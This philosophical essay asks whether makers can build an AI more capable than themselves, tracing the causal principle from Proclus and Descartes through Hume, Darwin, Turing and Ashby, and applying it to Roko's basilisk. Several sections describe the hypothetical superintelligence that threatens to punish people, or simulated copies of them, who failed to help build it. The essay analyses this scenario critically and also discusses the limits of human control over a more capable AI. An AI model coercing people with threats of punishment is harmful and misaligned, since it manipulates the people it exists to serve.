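# Can a creator produce something more capable than itself? The argument about superintelligent AI and Roko's basilisk

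## What does the argument say, and how does it bear on Roko's basilisk?

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future artificial superintelligence that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. A user called Roko put it forward in 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality and the future of AI. Most replies to it concern the machine's motives: once it existed, why would it bother to punish anyone? Another possible reply draws on a much older thought, that nothing can produce something greater than itself. If that is right, people cannot build a mind above their own level, and nobody need fear what such a mind would do. The reply runs in four steps:

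1. An effect cannot exceed its cause.
2. A superintelligence would exceed the people who made it.
3. So people cannot make a superintelligence.
4. So there will be no Roko's basilisk, since the basilisk would be a superintelligence of human making.

No critic of the basilisk appears to have published this argument. The four steps are a reconstruction and should not be attributed to any particular writer.

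*The Paradox of Up-Creation*, an undated essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly on The Technium, applies to AI the common intuition that a creation must be less capable than its creator. It does not mention the basilisk. The intuition seems natural because puppets do not breathe and statues do not have children, but Kelly does not accept it as a general law. Pocket calculators outperform the schoolchildren who use them, and evolution, a process with no intelligence, led from single cells to human minds. Kelly has the narrower worry that people may lack whatever it takes to invent a mind better than their own, just as a frog does and a chimpanzee probably does.

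That worry would support step 3 even without step 1. But it is a guess about one species that evidence could overturn, whereas step 1 is supposed to hold for every maker and everything made. The essay's pessimistic reading of the evidence is also out of date, because Kelly was writing when the chess computer Deep Blue was the only hopeful example available.

### What "exceed" has to mean

The argument is valid only if "exceed" has the same meaning in the first two steps. Descartes's version of the principle concerns how much reality a thing has. If step 1 is about degrees of reality and step 2 is about performance on cognitive tasks, nothing follows from combining them.

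In step 2, "superintelligence" has a fairly settled meaning, which is a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The words "virtually all" exclude systems that outdo people only at a limited set of tasks, as *hyper intelligence*, an overview page from the engineering association IEEE, explains. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, has a stricter version. A LessWrong page grades a machine in each domain as subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman, strongly superhuman or optimal, where optimal means that nothing could do better. A superintelligence must be either strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. Optimal performance is enough because in some games, such as tic-tac-toe, even a perfect player cannot beat a careful human.

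Both definitions compare the machine with human performers, but its makers might be a company of thousands drawing on several centuries of written knowledge. A system could beat every living person at every task and still fall short of what all those people can do together. Step 1 would permit such a system, even though it met the usual definition of a superintelligence. To close this gap in the argument, a defender has to read step 2 as comparing the machine with all its makers together, which is much more than the definition requires.

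### Three claims that can come apart

People who find the argument persuasive often treat three different claims as one. The production claim is that no creator can make something more capable than itself. The prediction claim is that no creator can foresee in detail what a more capable creation will do. The control claim is that no creator can fully determine how a more capable creation behaves.

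A weak chess player can write a strong chess program that beats them every time, so for chess the production claim is false. The prediction claim looks true, because the author cannot say which moves the program will play. The author still has a fair amount of control, since they can decide when the program plays, rewrite it or switch it off.

IBM's Deep Blue team was very nearly in this position. Horgan interviewed them in 1996 for *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, three weeks after the machine won the first game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and then lost the match four games to two. Joseph Hoane, one of the programmers, said of his own play, "Any cheap commercial program can thrash me." Deep Blue won the rematch the following year.

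Deep Blue's team could not predict its moves and could barely explain them afterwards. When IBM's publicist suggested explaining some of the moves from the first game, Murray Campbell replied that the search had covered about 20 billion moves, and his colleagues added that the machine printed only its main line. The machine could also behave differently when given the same position on the same hardware, because many processors were searching in parallel.

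Yet people still made the decisions beyond choosing moves. Deep Blue never accepted draws, so when Kasparov offered one early in the fifth game, the humans had to answer. They refused, and Deep Blue lost. The rules also allowed them to change the program between games.

A simpler program, with no such variation in it, separates prediction from control even more sharply. Its code fixes every move it will ever make in every position. The author has therefore determined its conduct completely, in one sense, without knowing what most of that conduct will be. (Whether the author has got the conduct he or she wanted is another matter, and for AI safety it is the one that counts.)

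One can also predict something without controlling it. In Read the Sequences' *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky says he has no idea what moves Kasparov would make, and asks what it then means to believe that Kasparov is a highly intelligent player. The belief has content because anyone who holds it expects Kasparov to win, even without knowing how. The prediction claim is about detail, so it doesn't rule out this kind of foresight.

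A defender of the production claim could reply to the chess example that chess is only one skill. In *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu*, an interview with Spicer (2005), Deep Blue's designer called the machine's domain very limited and said that if disaster had struck the building, the players would have run while Deep Blue sat there computing. The chess example therefore refutes the production claim as stated, which covers any capacity, but leaves open a weaker claim about general ability.

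The other reply is that the programmers were not the whole cause. Before the 1997 match they brought in a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, "to teach the computer", in Hsu's words. Benjamin played against it daily, taking back moves until he found where it went wrong. He also showed the team that it can help to line up pieces behind a file (a column of the board) and delay opening it, and Hsu built a bonus for this into the chip. So some of the machine's chess came from someone far better at chess than its programmers. But the machine went on to beat the world champion, who was a stronger player than Benjamin.

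The three claims also don't combine well into a single argument. The prediction and control claims are reasons to worry about what happens after a creator makes something more capable than itself. If the production claim is true, no creator ever does this, so the other two claims never apply.

### What Roko posted

On 22 July 2010 Roko published *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden* on LessWrong, about the personal downsides of giving heavily to reduce existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-run future. Roko wrote that people who give a great deal come under pressure from those around them, and mentioned someone important in the movement whose partner wanted them to give less for the sake of the relationship.

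The next day's post, which offered "solutions" to this burden, contained the basilisk. Roko deleted his writings when he left the site, but RationalWiki, a wiki generally hostile to LessWrong, quotes the central passage in its article *Roko's basilisk*. Roko wrote that if the arrival of superintelligent AI went well, the resulting AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks and gave less than all their disposable income. The less generous of those who had tried to help would find the new world "a living hell", while people who had ignored the subject would enjoy it.

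The AI in this story is, strangely, benevolent. Roko had in mind coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that would pursue human goals while leaving room for moral progress. More than 150,000 people die every day, and such an AI could save many of them, so it would want to have come into existence sooner. It could not change the past, but if people in 2010 expected it to punish those who gave too little, they might give more, and the AI would arrive earlier. This supposed incentive works only through what people anticipate, since the AI never sends them a message. Many of those who gave too little would be dead by then, so the AI might punish simulated copies of them. Roko added that it might single out people who had already thought of all this, so some readers thought the post was dangerous to read.

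Roko's solution was to buy a lottery ticket and firmly resolve to donate any winnings. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a version of the buyer wins in some branch of reality, so the buyer would have done their share. He called this the "Quantum Billionaire Trick" in the post's title.

Roko used the claim "if we build this AI, it will torture people" as a premise for not building it, as Rob Bensinger's *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015) points out. Later accounts often present the basilisk instead as a threat meant to raise money for building the AI. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would bring out a mob with pitchforks sooner than donations, Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob. He wanted the designers to replace CEV with something that could not use such threats on people working to reduce existential risk.

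Yudkowsky answered angrily, deleted the post and its comments within hours, and banned the subject. The ban made the story famous, and outsiders took it as a sign that LessWrong believed in the basilisk. According to LessWrong's wiki page, most users had rejected the idea at once, mainly because an AI that already exists gains nothing by punishing people for the past. Yudkowsky later explained that he had never thought Roko was right, but had feared that some repaired version of the idea might do harm. LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015.

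### Where the three claims strike

RationalWiki lists about a dozen assumptions that the basilisk depends on. Five matter most, and the three claims are much more relevant to some of these five than to others.

| What the basilisk needs | Production claim | Prediction claim | Control claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence is built | Strikes it | No effect | No effect |
| It would carry out the punishment | No separate effect | Undercuts confidence either way | Makes it harder to rule out |
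| People can foresee this | No separate effect | Strikes it, if the foresight must be detailed | No effect |
| Their foresight alters what they do | No separate effect | Strikes it indirectly | No effect |
| It can punish them or copies of them | No separate effect | No effect | Makes it harder to prevent |

If no maker can produce something more capable than itself, as the production claim holds, the basilisk argument would fail at the first row. According to RationalWiki, the novelist Charles Stross objects that a superintelligence might emerge from a long series of programs, each improving on the one before, so that humans would be its very distant ancestors and it would be absurd to punish them for so indirect a failure. The production claim would also rule out a superintelligence that emerged this way, because no program in the series could be more capable than the one before it.

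If the production claim is false, that removes only one reason to think the basilisk is impossible. The claims in the other four rows still need a defence.

The prediction claim is much closer to what critics have said. RationalWiki compares a person modelling a superintelligence to an ant modelling a human, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way even on purpose. The strength of this objection depends on how much a victim has to know. Someone may be able to foresee a general policy of punishment without knowing the details, just as one can expect Kasparov to win at chess without predicting his moves. And if people cannot tell what a superintelligence would do, they also cannot promise that it would not punish people.

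It also doesn't stop people from being frightened. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong's wider community, 142 of about 1,600 respondents said the basilisk had made them anxious, and another 189 said it had, but only because they worried about everything. The respondents chose to take part, so the results are weak evidence about anyone else. Some people clearly respond to the idea without being able to foresee anything, but their response gives an AI a reason to punish only if that response depends on what the AI would really do.

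None of the three claims rules out the copies in the last row. A copy of a human being would be less capable than a superintelligence, so even the production claim is consistent with a superintelligence making one. The difficulty is that an accurate copy of someone long dead would need a vast amount of data that no longer exists.

The control claim gives no protection against the basilisk. Roko's remedy was to design an AI that could not make such threats, and Yudkowsky said that if he had expected a design to torture people, he would "just build a different AI instead". Both assume that the makers can determine how an AI behaves, which they cannot fully do if the control claim is true.

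## Must a cause already contain whatever it produces?

The argument's first step, that an effect cannot exceed its cause, comes from Greek and medieval metaphysics. The philosophers who defended it mostly wanted to explain how everything depends on a first cause, or to prove that God exists. They were not asking what a craftsman can build, and much of the trouble with applying the principle to AI comes from using it to answer that question.

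### From Proclus to Descartes

The best-known proof is by Proclus, who headed the Platonic school in Athens in the fifth century. His *Elements of Theology*, also called *Metaphysical Elements*, sets out 211 propositions in the manner of Euclid. The seventh is that whatever produces something else is better than its product. He proves this by ruling out the two alternatives, that the producer is equal or inferior to its product.

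Suppose a product is equal to its producer. If the product cannot produce anything, it is inferior, because its producer can. If it can, and always produces its own equal, then everything is equal and nothing is better than anything else, which Proclus thinks plainly false. If it produces something unequal to itself, then it is not equal to its own producer, because equal powers produce equal things.

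Suppose the producer is inferior to its product. It gives the product existence and all its power, so it must be able to give the same power to itself. It would also want to, since all things desire the good. So it would have improved itself before making anything better, and could not have been inferior.

This last step is the one that matters for AI, and it fails for ordinary making. Joseph Hoane helped to build a chess machine far stronger than he was, but he could not give himself the same strength, because knowing how to program a computer is not knowing how to rearrange a brain. Proclus assumes that anyone who can produce a power somewhere can produce it in themselves. (A program that writes better programs might come closer to meeting this condition than a person does.)

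The assumption is more plausible for the kind of production Proclus had in mind. In proposition 18 he says that whatever gives being to others already is, in the primary sense, what it passes on, as a fire heats other things by being hot. A programmer does not give a program its skill at chess in this way. Proclus would also have rejected Charles Stross's long series of programs, each better than the last, because he holds in proposition 11 that a cause is superior to everything that follows from it, however many intermediaries there are.

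Medieval readers met these ideas in the *Liber de Causis*, an abstract of Proclus that circulated under Aristotle's name. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, wrote a commentary on it and knew that it came from Proclus. In the *Summa contra Gentiles*, translated as *Of God and His Creatures*, he holds that an agent makes something like itself. The likeness can be complete, as when human beings have a human child, or partial, as when a painter paints a picture. When it is partial, the effect already exists in the cause in a higher way.

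Children are a problem for anyone who uses this principle to argue that AI can't surpass its makers. They are human like their parents, yet they often become better than both parents at music or mathematics. Aquinas can accept this, because the likeness he describes is one of kind and doesn't limit how well the child can do anything.

In the seventeenth century, Descartes took it to be obvious that an efficient and total cause must have at least as much reality as its effect (*Meditations III-IV*). An efficient cause is whatever brings a thing about. Philosophers now call this claim about causes the causal adequacy principle. Descartes supported it by asking where an effect could get its reality, if not from its cause.

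"Reality" here comes in very few degrees, as Descartes explains in *Objections I and II, and Replies*. A substance has more reality than a quality, and an infinite substance has more than a finite one. A stone is a finite substance. Its shape is a quality, or "mode", of the stone, and has less reality because a shape cannot exist without something that has it. God is the only infinite substance.

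Descartes applied the principle to ideas as well as to things. A finite mind could be the source of its idea of a stone, since the stone is finite too. But the idea of God represents something infinite, so Descartes concluded that only an infinite being could have caused it, and that God therefore exists. He compared this with the idea of a very ingenious machine, whose intricacy must really be present in whatever caused the idea. The comparison applies only to designs that somebody has in mind, so it is not a general limit on inventors. Deep Blue's designers did not have most of its moves in mind, so this form of the principle does not apply to those moves.

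A cause can contain what it produces in two ways. It contains a feature formally if it has that very feature, and eminently if it has something greater that can fill the same role. Jonathan Bennett, in his English version of Descartes, renders these terms as "straightforwardly" and "in a higher form". Descartes says we understand God to have knowledge and power straightforwardly, but length only in a higher form.

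Eminent containment lets a defender of the principle answer easy counterexamples. Striking cold flint against cold steel produces a hot spark, for example, but the defender can reply that the blow contained the heat in a higher form. This reply is empty unless we can tell what a cause contains eminently without first seeing what it produces. Otherwise, the principle amounts to the claim that a cause can produce only what it can produce. Descartes has an independent test across his three degrees, where a substance outranks its qualities and God outranks everything, but he offers none for comparing two finite substances.

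Descartes's main argument for the principle is that anything in the effect that was not in the cause would have come from nothing. This does not follow. The heat of the spark came from the blow, whether or not the blow was hot, so it did not come from nothing. A thing can produce a feature it does not already have, and Descartes needs a reason to think otherwise.

### The objection from flies

Some of Descartes's first readers thought that nature provided counterexamples to the principle. The second set of objections, mainly by the French friar Marin Mersenne, says that sun, rain and earth produce plants, flies and other animals. (Many people then believed that flies could form without parents.) Sun, rain and earth have no life, which the objectors considered nobler than mere bodily existence, so they concluded that an effect can have something its cause lacked.

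Descartes replied that animals lack reason, so any perfection they have is also present in inanimate bodies. If they do have some further perfection, he argued, they must have received it from elsewhere, and sun, rain and earth are not their "adequate causes". He added that even if nobody can find a cause with everything the fly has, it would be irrational to doubt the principle, because there may be undiscovered causes.

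The reply about missing causes protects the principle from any counterexample, because a surprising effect would only show that the list of causes was incomplete. This also makes the principle useless for prediction. If researchers built a superintelligence tomorrow, a defender could say, as Descartes did about the fly, that its total cause must have been richer than anyone had noticed. The principle therefore gives no reason to expect that researchers won't build one.

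The reply about reason helps a critic of AI even less. Descartes thought that animals were complex machines and that no physical body could think. He would presumably have classed a computer with the flies, as an arrangement of matter with no perfection that other matter lacks. On that view, a machine's performance, however good, would not violate the causal principle. Descartes would have denied that the machine was thinking, but the basilisk only needs to work out what people did and punish them for it.

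The same objectors raised a case closer to superintelligence. They wrote that people can form the idea of an angel, even though an angel is more perfect than a person and did not give them the idea. Descartes entirely agreed, and said a mind can put this idea together from its ideas of God and of man. So he accepted that a finite mind can conceive of a better finite mind without meeting one, though he was not discussing whether it could build one.

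### Can matter produce thought?

John Locke, also arguing for the existence of God about fifty years after Descartes, gave the principle a form that sounds more like an objection to machines. He argued that a pebble left to itself would stay a lump forever, unable even to start moving. Even if matter had always been in motion, its particles could push and resist one another but never produce thought by doing so, however small they were. Combining them into a system would only give them new positions relative to one another. Locke concluded that because thinking beings exist now, something that thinks must always have existed, and it must have at least all the perfections that ever come to exist later.

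The narrower part of this argument, about unthinking matter, is not an objection to AI, because the people who build computers can think. Locke also allowed that God might have given matter the power to think, so he did not consider a thinking body impossible. The broader part, about perfections, restates the older principle that a cause must already contain whatever it produces.

In *God and Matter in Locke*, Bennett says Locke makes a plain mistake by treating "nothing" as a thing. Locke takes the statement that an event was caused by nothing to mean that something called "nothing" caused it, and he objects that this cause is too feeble to produce anything real. But the statement means only that the event had no cause. Perhaps every event does have a cause, Bennett says, but it is not absurd to suppose otherwise. The same criticism seems to apply to Descartes, who said that "nothing" cannot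 be a cause because it would not contain the features found in the effect.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume attacked this kind of argument in his *Treatise of Human Nature*, which began to appear in 1739. He first sets out the case that matter cannot think. According to this case, matter and motion remain only matter and motion however they vary, so it seems absurd that moving in a circle should be just motion while moving in an ellipse is a moral reflection. Hume says that few people have been able to resist this argument, although nothing is easier to refute.

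Hume's refutation depends on how people learn what causes what. He argues that they never perceive a connection between a cause and its effect. Their only evidence is that one kind of thing regularly follows another. So before any experience, "any thing may produce any thing", however little the two resemble each other.

Hume's example is a lever with a pound weight at each end. Nobody could tell from examining the weights that their distances from the centre would affect how they move. If a position of bodies can never cause thought because it is only a position of bodies, then it can never cause motion either, yet everyone knows that it does. Experience also connects matter with thought, since changes in the body change what a person thinks and feels.

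He also gives those who still object two options. If they insist that one thing causes another only where the mind can perceive the connection between them, then nothing is a cause, not even God, because nobody perceives how God's will produces its effects either. If they accept regular conjunction as enough, then motion can be a cause of thought.

Many philosophers reject Hume's account of causation and hold that causes have real powers. The objection to the containment principle still holds on their view, as long as people have to discover those powers by observation. Physics has some laws that resemble the principle, such as the law that a closed system cannot end up with more energy than it started with. But physicists established conservation of energy by measurement, and it applies to a quantity they can define. Nobody has found a similar law for intelligence. Hume's argument removes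 one way of knowing in advance that people cannot build a superintelligence, but it does not show that they can.

### Natural selection as a counterexample

The theory of natural selection added an example to this dispute that Hume did not have. Organisms vary and pass on many of their variations. Variations that improve survival or reproduction become more common, and later variations build on them. *Natural Induction* (2024), a paper about how adaptation arises, credits Darwin with showing that at least one natural process can produce adaptive organisation without a designer. Natural selection produced human minds, which can understand things, although nothing in the process itself needs to understand anything.

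Beverley, one of Darwin's early critics, saw this clearly and thought it ridiculous. In *The Darwinian theory of the transmutation of species* (1867), he complained that Darwin had put "Absolute Ignorance" in the place of "Absolute Wisdom". According to the theory, he wrote, to make a perfect and beautiful machine "it is not requisite to know how ...". He called this a strange inversion of reasoning.

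In *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), the philosopher Daniel Dennett accepts the complaint as an accurate summary of Darwin's theory and defends the idea Beverley found absurd. (Dennett cites Beverley as MacKenzie, with the date 1868.) Before Darwin, Dennett says, people had a "trickle-down" theory of creation, in which everything comes from something more exalted. Darwin replaced it with a "bubble-up" theory, in which complicated things come from simpler ones by many small steps.

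Dennett finds a second inversion in the work of Alan Turing, the mathematician who set out the theory of computing machines in 1936. At that time, computers were people, many of whom had degrees in mathematics. Turing showed that a machine could do their arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett calls this kind of ability "competence without comprehension", though he adds that as the competence grows, it becomes harder to believe that no comprehension is involved.

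He also gives an example in which people make the improvement. Toolmakers use an earlier straightedge to make each new one, and over the centuries they have made them more and more exact. If every tool had to be at least as good as its product, straightedges could not have improved.

Engineers can make metal plates flatter than any that existed before by comparing three plates with one another. Two plates can fit together perfectly while one bulges and the other is hollow, but if three plates fit one another in every pairing, all three must be flat. A worker scrapes away the high spots until every pair fits. The extra accuracy comes from this testing and correction, so nobody needs a perfect plate to copy.

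A defender of the principle might answer the counterexample of natural selection by saying that evolution is itself an extremely capable designer, which over billions of years has produced eyes and brains that no engineer can match, so the human mind does not exceed its cause in designing ability. But this defender gives up the idea that a cause must have understanding in order to produce it. If a process with no understanding counts as capable enough to produce minds, engineers could hope to set up another such process, and their own intelligence would not be the limit.

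Religious critics argue instead that evolution was never the total cause. The botanist Asa Gray, who defended Darwin in America, argued in essays collected in *Darwiniana* (1876) that the theory was not atheistic and that God could achieve a design indirectly. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris goes further. According to Dennett, he accepts that natural selection produces adaptations, but thinks it could not have produced human minds without the help of God's intelligence.

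The philosopher Alvin Plantinga argues that belief in evolution without God undermines itself. If unguided evolution produced human faculties, he says, they are probably unreliable, so nobody should trust the reasoning that led them to believe in unguided evolution. Dennett replies that animals with accurate senses generally do better than those without. Engineers can also check that accuracy independently, for example by measuring how sharply an eagle sees. This reply works well for eyes and ears but is less conclusive for abstract reasoning, which few of our ancestors needed to survive. For abstract reasoning, Dennett relies on language and science, which let people find and correct many of their own errors.

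Whichever of them is right about God, the religious answer does not save the argument against AI. If God stands behind everything that natural causes do, as Gray holds, then God also stands behind what engineers do. An infinite being contains any finite degree of intelligence, so the total cause of a superintelligence would be more than adequate. On Conway Morris's view, minds might need some divine help that a laboratory could not count on. But that would apply equally to a machine with the mind of a dull child, so it has no bearing on whether an effect can exceed its cause.

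### What the principle implies for AI

Step 1 of the argument, read as Descartes meant it, does not rule out people making a superintelligence. A person is a finite substance, and a superintelligence would be finite too, however good it was at science or persuasion. On Descartes's scale, it would have at most the same degree of reality as a person, and would exceed people only in performance.

A defender of the principle can reply that Descartes did rank finite minds in some way, since he called angels more perfect than people. He also stated the principle in a stronger form, which requires every perfection in a thing to be present in its "first and adequate cause". If skill at mathematics is a perfection, then a machine's greater skill needs a source, even though the machine and its makers are on the same level of the three-level scale.

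But the stronger form is still about the total cause, and the makers are only part of that. The total cause of an AI system includes its hardware, the data, the environment in which it learns or is tested, and the mathematics and engineering that its makers inherited. Some of these contribute things that nobody on the team knows. Deep Blue's programmers got part of its chess from Joel Benjamin, and its speed came from chips that could examine positions far faster than he could. (How much information an environment can add to a program is partly a question for mathematics.)

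Human inventors depend on the same kind of help. Dennett describes language and culture as "cranes", meaning unmiraculous innovations that make further design easier. Through them, each generation learns skills that others worked out earlier, and people can even pass on a recipe they only half understand. An engineer creating something new draws on centuries of other people's trial and error as well as their own intelligence.

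So the argument against superintelligence needs a single meaning for "cause", and it goes wrong in a different place on each reading.

| What counts as the cause | Can the effect exceed it? | Would a superintelligence exceed it? |
|---|---|---|
| The individual designer | Yes, as chess programs exceed their programmers at chess | Yes, by definition |
| All the makers together | Nothing in the principle rules it out, since they are still only part of the total cause | Perhaps, but the usual definition does not require it |
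| The total cause | Not if the principle is true | There is no reason to think so |

The argument looks convincing when someone takes "cause" to mean the total cause in step 1 and the designer in step 2. If "cause" keeps one meaning throughout, at least one of the steps is unsupported.

A defender could fall back on Kevin Kelly's narrower worry that people in particular may be unable to invent a better mind, but the meaning of the word "cause" can't establish that. It depends on whether a designer can set up a process that chooses better than the designer does. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby appealed to such a process to answer the argument that only a designer could have produced living things.

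## Can a designer build a machine that chooses better than the designer?

When such a process runs on a computer, the usual objection is that a machine can do only what people instruct it to do. Ada Lovelace gave this objection its classic form in 1843, before anyone had built a general-purpose computer. Charles Babbage had designed one, the Analytical Engine, and Luigi Menabrea, a military engineer, published an account in French of Babbage's 1840 lectures on it in Turin. Lovelace translated the account into English and, working closely with Babbage, added long notes that warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the engine. It "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", she wrote, though it can do whatever people know how to order it to do.

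This sounds like the production claim, but Lovelace thought the engine could do better than the people who used it. She mentioned about 295 numbers that astronomers had worked out to describe irregularities in the moon's motion. The people who calculated them agreed exactly on only 101, and disagreed about whether 14 of them were positive or negative. She expected the engine to eliminate errors of calculation. Its users also didn't have to solve a problem before giving it to the engine, as long as they knew which operations it should perform. In her longest example, 25 operation cards are enough to compute the Bernoulli numbers, an important sequence in mathematics, one after another without end.

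Her objection is consistent with a machine outperforming its makers at anything they can reduce to steps, and seems to rule out only a machine that finds a method nobody gave it.

### Turing's replies

Turing (1950) answered "Lady Lovelace's objection" in several ways. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that the machines Lovelace knew about gave her no reason to expect originality, but that this did not make originality impossible for a machine. He also pointed out that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer. With enough speed and storage, it could imitate any other digital computer, so if any digital computer can originate something, the Analytical Engine could have too.

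Turing's best-known reply is that machines often took him by surprise. He admitted this was largely because he had guessed hastily, and wrongly, what they would do. Surprise is weak evidence of originality, since dice surprise people too. His more serious point was that people don't see all the consequences of a fact as soon as they learn it, though he thought philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume they do. Someone can know all the rules of chess and still play badly, so people can learn something new from a machine that works out the consequences of what they already know.

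The most important reply here is that a machine can learn. Turing guessed that a program able to pass for a human being in conversation would need about a billion binary digits, and he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working steadily for fifty years might manage it if they never threw anything away. He suggested it would be quicker to write a program resembling a child's mind and teach it. Experimenters would try one child machine after another and keep those that learned well. Turing compared this to evolution but expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a fix.

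Turing wrote that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Lovelace's sentence remains true of this machine in one sense, because its makers knew how to order it to learn. But they need not know how to do what it learns to do, so the sentence no longer implies a limit on its abilities.

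*Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) finds a version of the objection in current arguments against using AI in qualitative research, and suggests that Turing would have asked instead whether the system produces new and useful insights. Others have tried to turn the objection into a test. According to *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025), Bringsjord and colleagues proposed in 2001 that a machine should pass if it produces something by a process that it can repeat but its designer cannot explain. The problem with this test is that the result depends on the designer as much as on the machine. A machine that passes today could fail next year without having changed, because its designer has come to understand it. Riedl's 2014 version instead requires a piece of work that meets criteria a human judge has set in ordinary language.

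### Ashby's chess player

W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist and a leading figure in early cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, an online notebook about his work, lists Norbert Wiener and Herbert Simon among those he influenced. Ashby spoke about a mechanical chess player at the Macy Foundation's cybernetics conference in March 1952 and published *Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?* the same year (Asaro 1999, *Bibliography*).

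Ashby wanted a machine that would win by better judgement rather than by sheer calculation. If the designer could look only three moves ahead, he wanted to limit the machine to three moves as well. He compared the designer to a father who wants his son to become a champion. A father who only drills the boy in his own way of playing will at best produce another player like himself. He would do better to let the boy try things and learn from the results. Similarly, a random source would vary the way the machine played, and the machine would keep or discard each variation based on the outcomes of its games.

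Two engineers at the Macy conference, Julian Bigelow and Jerome Wiesner, objected to the random source. They said that randomness adds no information and so cannot make the machine better than its designer. They also thought the random source would do no better than a systematic search through the possibilities.

An example of Turing's supports their point. To find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits, one can start at 51 and work upwards, or try numbers at random. Turing used this example to explain why a learning machine should probably include a random element. But the only such number is 81, which the systematic search reaches on the 31st try, while random guessing with no record of earlier guesses takes 149 tries on average. Turing's defence of the random method works better when there are many solutions and a systematic search might start in a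 long stretch without any.

*The role of randomness in cybernetic systems* (Gaines, 1974) describes a control problem that a simple random machine can solve but no deterministic machine with a finite number of internal states can. This disproves the claim that randomness never helps, but it doesn't show that randomness gives a machine any information about chess.

Ashby's chess machine learns from winning and losing, and a systematic search would need those results just as much. In *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of Ashby's collected papers, the editor, Roger Conant, explains the 1952 paper. He says that the argument from design for God's existence rests on a claim taken to be self-evident, that a machine cannot show more design than its designer put into it. Ashby answered that a machine can do so if it can use information from its own experience. The true designer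 is then both the machine's builder and the environment that keeps sending it information.

Ashby is again distinguishing the designer from the total cause, but he also explains how the rest of the cause gets into the machine. Turing noticed a limit on the rate. He wrote that if a teacher can communicate only by rewards and punishments, the amount of information the pupil receives can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A chess machine that learned only whether it had won or lost each game would therefore get at most one bit (the answer to one yes-or-no question) per game. It would learn faster if it could also study its opponents' moves, and Turing wanted other channels of instruction for the same reason.

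### Selection in two stages

Ashby returned to the subject in 1956 with a more ambitious paper, *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*. He wanted machines that could solve social and economic problems too hard for any human, and he thought people of average intelligence could build them. He argued that waiting for a genius was pointless, because hardly anyone had a measured IQ above 150 and nobody had one above 200. The Romans might have tried to increase physical power by breeding stronger slaves, but the real advance came from the steam engine.

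Ashby saw solving a problem as selecting an answer. Possible answers are easy to generate, because any random process will produce the right one eventually. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1, for example, has thirteen symbols. If each could be any of 50 characters, 73 binary digits can specify it. Ashby calculated that if one reads the left and right turns of colliding molecules as binary digits, every cubic centimetre of air produces the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. A child may doodle it too, but will just as readily write cos²x + sin²x = 2. Learning mathematics makes the child write fewer equations and choose better ones.

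He then considered a critic who says that a device can select only what its designer made it select, and so "can do no more than he can". Ashby thought this plausible enough to deserve a careful answer. A medieval engineer, he said, could have argued in the same way that no machine would ever amplify a man's power, since nobody gets more work out of a lever or pulley than he puts in. Yet one man shovelling coal can keep a factory running. He first uses his own energy to lift the coal into the furnace, and then the energy in the burning coal drives the wheels. Energy is conserved at both stages, but the second involves far more of it.

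A designer can do the same with selection, using a little of it to choose something that will do most of the selecting. For example, a gardener chooses a sieve, which then separates out the stones. The directors of a firm appoint a personnel manager, who then chooses the rest of the staff.

Ashby quantified this with the example of a telephone call. Someone who needs a plumber knows of two, Brown and Green, and chooses Green, a selection of log₂(2) = 1 bit. A secretary then finds Green's number in a directory of 50,000, a selection of log₂(50,000), or about 15.6 bits. Both have selected Green, but the secretary did so from a much larger set. Ashby used the term "selection amplifier" for a device that selects over a greater range than its designer covered in designing it.

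The machine he imagined would be linked to an economy, or to a model of one. Its designers would state the conditions it had to meet. His examples were fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a family income of more than £500 a year. The machine would keep changing the arrangements until all the conditions held, and then stop. The designers would choose the conditions without knowing which arrangement would meet them.

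Ashby had already built a small machine that worked on this principle, the Homeostat. It had four boxes of electrical components that acted on one another, and four needles that were supposed to stay in the centre. If someone changed the connections and the needles drifted off, the machine tried new settings until the needles came back and stayed. The settings came from about 300,000 combinations that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers without working out which would succeed.

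### Amplified intelligence or delegated search?

The telephone example is weaker than it seems, because choosing Green takes one bit only because the caller already has two names in mind. The name "Green" is enough to single out one entry among 50,000, so it carries all 15.6 bits, and the secretary adds only the number. If the caller instead asked for the cheapest plumber in the directory, the secretary would have to call around and might find someone the caller had never heard of. That request is much more like the economic machine's task, because the machine's designers know what they want but not how to get it.

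The number of bits is also a poor measure of intelligence. A lottery machine selects one combination out of millions without being intelligent. Ashby knew that the selection has to be appropriate, but his arithmetic doesn't measure whether it is. It leads him to suggest that because a workman can control ten thousand times his own muscle power, an amplifier of the same ratio would give a thinker an IQ of a million. IQ scores compare people with one another, so multiplying one by ten thousand is meaningless.

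One might therefore say that Ashby's machine has no intelligence and that the designer has merely delegated a search. Garry Kasparov similarly wrote that his loss to Deep Blue was a human achievement by the IBM team, and that the computer was intelligent only in the way that a programmable alarm clock is. Yudkowsky (1999), in a message headed *Re: Deep Blue - white paper*, attributed the result to brute force and called the machine "an autonomic process that happened to play chess".

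If intelligence means understanding, they may be right. But the second step of the argument against the basilisk defines superintelligence by performance, and delegated search can improve performance. A machine that only searched would meet that definition if its search worked in virtually every domain.

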